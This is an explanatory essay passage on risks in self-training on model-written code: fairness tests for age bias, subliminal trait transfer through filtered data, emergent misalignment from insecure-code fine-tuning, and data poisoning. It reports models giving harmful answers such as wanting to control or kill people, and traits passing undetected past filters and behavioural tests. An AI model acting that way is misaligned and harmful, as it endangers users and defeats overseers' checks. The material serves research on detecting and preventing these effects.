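A developer can also turn a specific requirement into a test. To reject programs that use an unwanted library, it is usually enough to check their import lines. For the journalism function, this test checks whether age affects the result:

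```python
def test_age_makes_no_difference():
    results = {
        suitable(Person(degree="journalism", graduated=2010, age=age))
        for age in (25, 40, 60)
    }
    assert len(results) == 1
```

The test creates three people who differ only in age and collects the function's distinct answers. The function with the age limit accepts the 40-year-old and rejects the other two, so it fails the test. Developers still need ordinary tests, because a function that rejected everyone would treat all three the same and pass.

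Someone also has to decide which attributes should not matter. For example, a test like this would reject a correct program that enforces the minimum age for a driving licence. Rabbi and colleagues had a language model decide from the task description, ruling out every attribute that the task didn't explicitly require. Other models then reviewed and repaired the code. This reduced bias by 65% compared with a single model writing the code, and correctness rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But their measure of correctness counts the use of a sensitive attribute as an error, so part of that improvement follows from the definition.

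Even a well-chosen fairness test can miss unfair rules. Suppose the model replaces the age limit with a rule about the year of graduation:

```python
def suitable(person):
    return person.degree == "journalism" and person.graduated >= 2000
```

This version passes because all three people in the test graduated in 2010. In practice, it would reject most journalism graduates over about 50. Changing only age can't reveal a rule based on something correlated with age. To find it, the developer would have to run the function on realistic records and compare acceptance rates between age groups.

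The test also covers only journalism graduates aged 25, 40 and 60. It would miss an upper limit of 70, or an age limit that applied only to people with another degree. Sun and colleagues read the code instead of running it because a test may never reach the unfair part of a program. But their check looks for rules that name a sensitive attribute, so it would also miss the rule about graduation year.

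## Traits passed on through code that looks clean

A reviewer who knows what to look for can find an age limit or an unsafe database query by reading the program. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that models can also pass on traits that leave no visible sign in their output. A fondness for a particular animal and a general tendency towards harmful behaviour both passed through number sequences, written-out reasoning and code. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

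### From teacher to student

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the procedure and repeat part of it:

1. The researchers give one copy of a model the trait, either by fine-tuning it or through a system prompt, which is a standing instruction such as "You love owls". This copy is the teacher.
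2. The teacher does an unrelated task, such as writing code.
3. A filter removes every output that refers to the trait, openly or subtly.
4. A second copy of the model, without the trait, trains on what is left. This is the student.

If the teacher's trait is a preference for owls, the filter would discard a program with a variable named `owl_count`. The researchers then ask the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is. They train a control student in the same way on output from a model without the trait, so a difference between the two students must come from the trait and not from training on code in general.

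Student models picked up traits from filtered code. But Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that number sequences gave the strongest effect, and most later studies use numbers. The filter for numbers is also stricter, because it can reject anything except digits and punctuation. In Cloud and colleagues' number experiments, it removed 23% to 38% of the output, and each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

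Van der Weijden and colleagues had a teacher model that favoured Donald Trump continue number sequences. A student based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on these sequences named Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. This was an extreme case, and when the teacher favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, the same model became less likely to name that animal. Traits also passed through sequences of chess moves, though usually more weakly.

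A simple classifier scored only 0.53 at distinguishing the teachers' numbers from the control numbers, where 0.5 is chance. A filter that inspects one output at a time would therefore have had little basis for distinguishing them.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the effect. In its simplest form, let the teacher and student start with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For a coding task, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's output responds to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

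$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta)=\eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The overlap can't be negative, so the student moves in the teacher's direction, or at least not in the opposite one. This holds for any task, even one unrelated to the trait.

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Suppose its answer to an input (u, v) is au + bv, where the input (1, 0) is a question about owls and (1, 2) is a coding task. The teacher and student both start with a = 0 and b = 0. Training on owls raises the teacher's a to 1, which also raises its answer to the coding task from 0 to 1. The student trains only on the coding task. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, one step towards the teacher's answer changes the student's weights to a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, which raises its answer to the owl question from 0 to 0.1.

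Now suppose the student had started with a = 0 and b = 1. Its answer to the coding task would be 2, which is higher than the teacher's, so the same step would lower a to −0.1 and move the student's answer to the owl question away from the teacher's.

The guarantee covers only one small training step, while real training takes many. It does not specify the size of the movement, which could be zero. It also assumes that the student imitates the teacher's answers unfiltered, but a test suite selects among those answers and so changes what the student imitates.

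The experiments mostly agree with the theory about the starting model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that traits passed between two models in Cloud and colleagues' experiments only if the models shared a starting model or behaved very similarly. It also cites Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026), who passed a trait between different kinds of model through ordinary language and suggest that earlier attempts failed partly because they used number sequences. Code contains ordinary language in its names and comments, so experiments with numbers may understate how well it carries traits between unrelated models.

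### Teacher and student in a training loop

Self-training often meets the condition of a shared starting model, because the teacher and the student are versions of one model.

In the first round the teacher and student are identical, so Δ is zero and the student can learn only what the filter's selection adds. In later rounds, the result depends on whether the developer keeps training the same model or restarts from the original. Amin and colleagues continued training the previous round's model, so any trait it had acquired would stay in its weights unless further training removed it. Schröder restarted from the original model in every round. If the latest model writes the training data in a loop like this, its traits can reach the fresh copy only through that data, which is possible because both models started from the same original.

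Other ways that model-written code gets into training data often don't meet the condition of a shared starting model. A company that trains a small model on a competitor's output usually starts from a different model than the competitor did. A new model trained from scratch usually has a different starting point too, even if its predecessor wrote much of the training data. *Formal Disco* met the condition only in the later rounds, when Qwen also trained on its own programs.

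### Disagreement about the cause

Blank and colleagues explain the effect with steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. They found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector during training. The vector makes the model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes the numbers or code the model writes, in ways peculiar to that model. The filter removes the talk about cats and leaves the other changes. The student acquires the vector, and the fondness for cats, by learning to imitate those changes.

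To test this, they replaced the student's activity along the learned direction with the original model's, which removed more than half of the trait. They report that a single direction also accounts for most of the transfer through filtered code. Traits that a vector could not produce directly, such as a fondness for frogs, also did not pass to students.

The explanation also fits the failures between unrelated models. Adding Olmo 3's vectors made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written with the same trait. But the vectors helped in every test between two versions of Olmo 3 with different later training. Two products that a company builds from one base model might therefore be close enough to pass on traits.

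Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to ordinary training. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect depends on this method. The effect was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size, with different best sizes for cat and eagle preferences, and it disappeared when all the weights were trained. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences when they trained all the weights of three models. But *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) did find transfer when all the weights were trained, using a teacher with a steering vector instead of a system prompt.

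The effect also depends on the system prompt and the model. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt it had trained with, and 12.9% without one. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B for any trait or task, and they don't know why.

Evidence for the effect has nevertheless grown. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in seven new tasks and uses the theory to search for hidden traits. The teacher model generates several unrelated datasets, and the researchers train a copy of the base model on each, then look for what the weight changes have in common. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference that is related to the teacher's but not the same, which a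 test for the original trait alone could miss.

Traits may also pass through the selection step. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model that judges answers can pass a trait to the model it scores, even though the scored model never trains on the judge's text. The effect appeared with some traits and scored models but not others, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the differences between the judges' scores. This could be a problem for developers who use a model rather than a compiler to grade code.

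### Insecure code and behaviour outside programming

Training on code can also change a model's general behaviour without a hidden signal. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on programming requests answered with code that had security weaknesses. The models then gave harmful answers, including some about wanting to control or kill people, to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

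The rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate of the general effect.

Two control datasets did not have this effect. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The security weaknesses alone therefore can't explain the change. A likely explanation is that the model learned from the situation, in which a user asks for help and gets a harmful program without a warning.

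A functional test can't detect this difference because it checks only how the program runs, not why the user wanted it or whether the answer disclosed the weakness. The unsafe email lookup described earlier would pass in both cases. Much of the working code that models write is insecure, so a filtered training set could contain many such examples. But Betley and colleagues' main dataset consisted of insecure answers, while a real collection mixes secure and insecure ones, so these rates don't predict what an ordinary self-training loop would do.

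The effect is also less general than the first results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained two versions of each model on 5,400 code examples, one version on secure code and the other on insecure code. They asked both versions to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The DeepSeek-V3.1 version trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

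GPT-4o showed the effect again, most strongly on questions about deception, where the gap between the versions was 23.1 percentage points. Of 12 open models, only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in the original study was much smaller than these two, so size can't be the whole explanation, though the studies also used different questions and scoring.

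Schreiber and Goldstein found that the harmful behaviour appeared late in training. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the behaviour emerged, and stopping there avoided it. A self-training loop that keeps training one model on similar code may go well past that point. Schreiber and Goldstein trained for a single pass over fixed data and did not test a loop.

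Unlike a subliminal trait, the insecure code in these experiments is visible to anyone who understands security, and a good enough scanner could remove it. But the scanner might not help if the model that wrote the code was already misaligned, because Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can also pass through filtered data to a student with the same starting model.

### Planted content that rarely spread

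Other traits hardly spread at all. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined models trained on deliberately manipulated data, for example to make them always praise a particular politician. The manipulation worked when a request concerned that politician. The researchers then had the models answer ordinary requests, as a developer would to produce training data, and found the planted content in fewer than 0.1% of the answers.

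The reason was that ordinary requests rarely involve the planted topic. At most 0.24% of requests were relevant in the collections that Liang and colleagues examined. Manipulating the first model more heavily would not change this, because the attacker doesn't choose the requests that the next developer uses.

This is compatible with subliminal learning. An instruction to love owls is active during every task, so it can slightly alter everything the teacher writes. A model that misbehaves on only one topic may answer other requests almost exactly as it did before, in which case JΔ is close to zero for most tasks and the student has little to learn from. Still, Liang and colleagues counted visible content in the data, and subliminal learning is a reason not to infer from clean data alone that the next model is unaffected.

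Whether code passes on a trait depends largely on how often ordinary tasks bring the trait out. A weakness planted in how a model uses one obscure library would rarely appear in a general set of exercises, while a habit of writing unsafe database queries would appear whenever an exercise involved a database.

### From one step to ten rounds

These results all concern a single step from one model to the next. Vo and colleagues used number sequences to study whether a trait grows when the student becomes a teacher. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, filtered the numbers it generated, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated this for ten generations in three separate chains.

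The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first generation of students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The trait faded slowly, and between the fifth generation and the tenth, each model kept about 93% of its predecessor's rate. The experiment can't show whether the rate would reach zero. Also, two of the three chains started from teachers chosen because the filter kept most of their output.

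The filter kept between 1.5% and 96.5% of the number sequences from eight teachers, although all eight were trained in the same way except for random variation and mentioned owls in every answer. In two other tests with larger trained components, the filter kept 14.9% and 6.2%, and the first students mentioned owls in 1.7% of answers and in none. The smaller amount of data, the larger components, or both may explain why those students showed so little of the trait.

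A trait can also remain when a behavioural test no longer detects it. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. When Vo and colleagues added a student's shift to the original model's activity, that model began to mention owls, even without the system prompt.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied traits visible in the text, including flattery, superstition and misalignment. Each model trained on its predecessor's writing. When they restarted from the original model in each round, the traits usually persisted or faded. In one set of 270 runs on free-form documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12. In the chat experiments, growth usually disappeared when they repeated a run with a different random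 seed. Growth also tended to damage the writing, and one superstitious model eventually produced almost nothing but lucky emojis.

The exception was a loop in which each round continued training the previous model on pairs of answers, with a preferred answer from the latest model and a rejected one from the original. Traits often grew over several rounds while the text stayed mostly coherent. The growth largely vanished when Roe and colleagues restarted from the original model each round.

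Neither group used code. The closest coding method is CodeDPO, but it picks the preferred programs by test results, and Zhang and colleagues ran it for only one round. If the preferred programs kept sharing a trait that the rejected ones lacked over more rounds, each round of training would push the model towards that trait.
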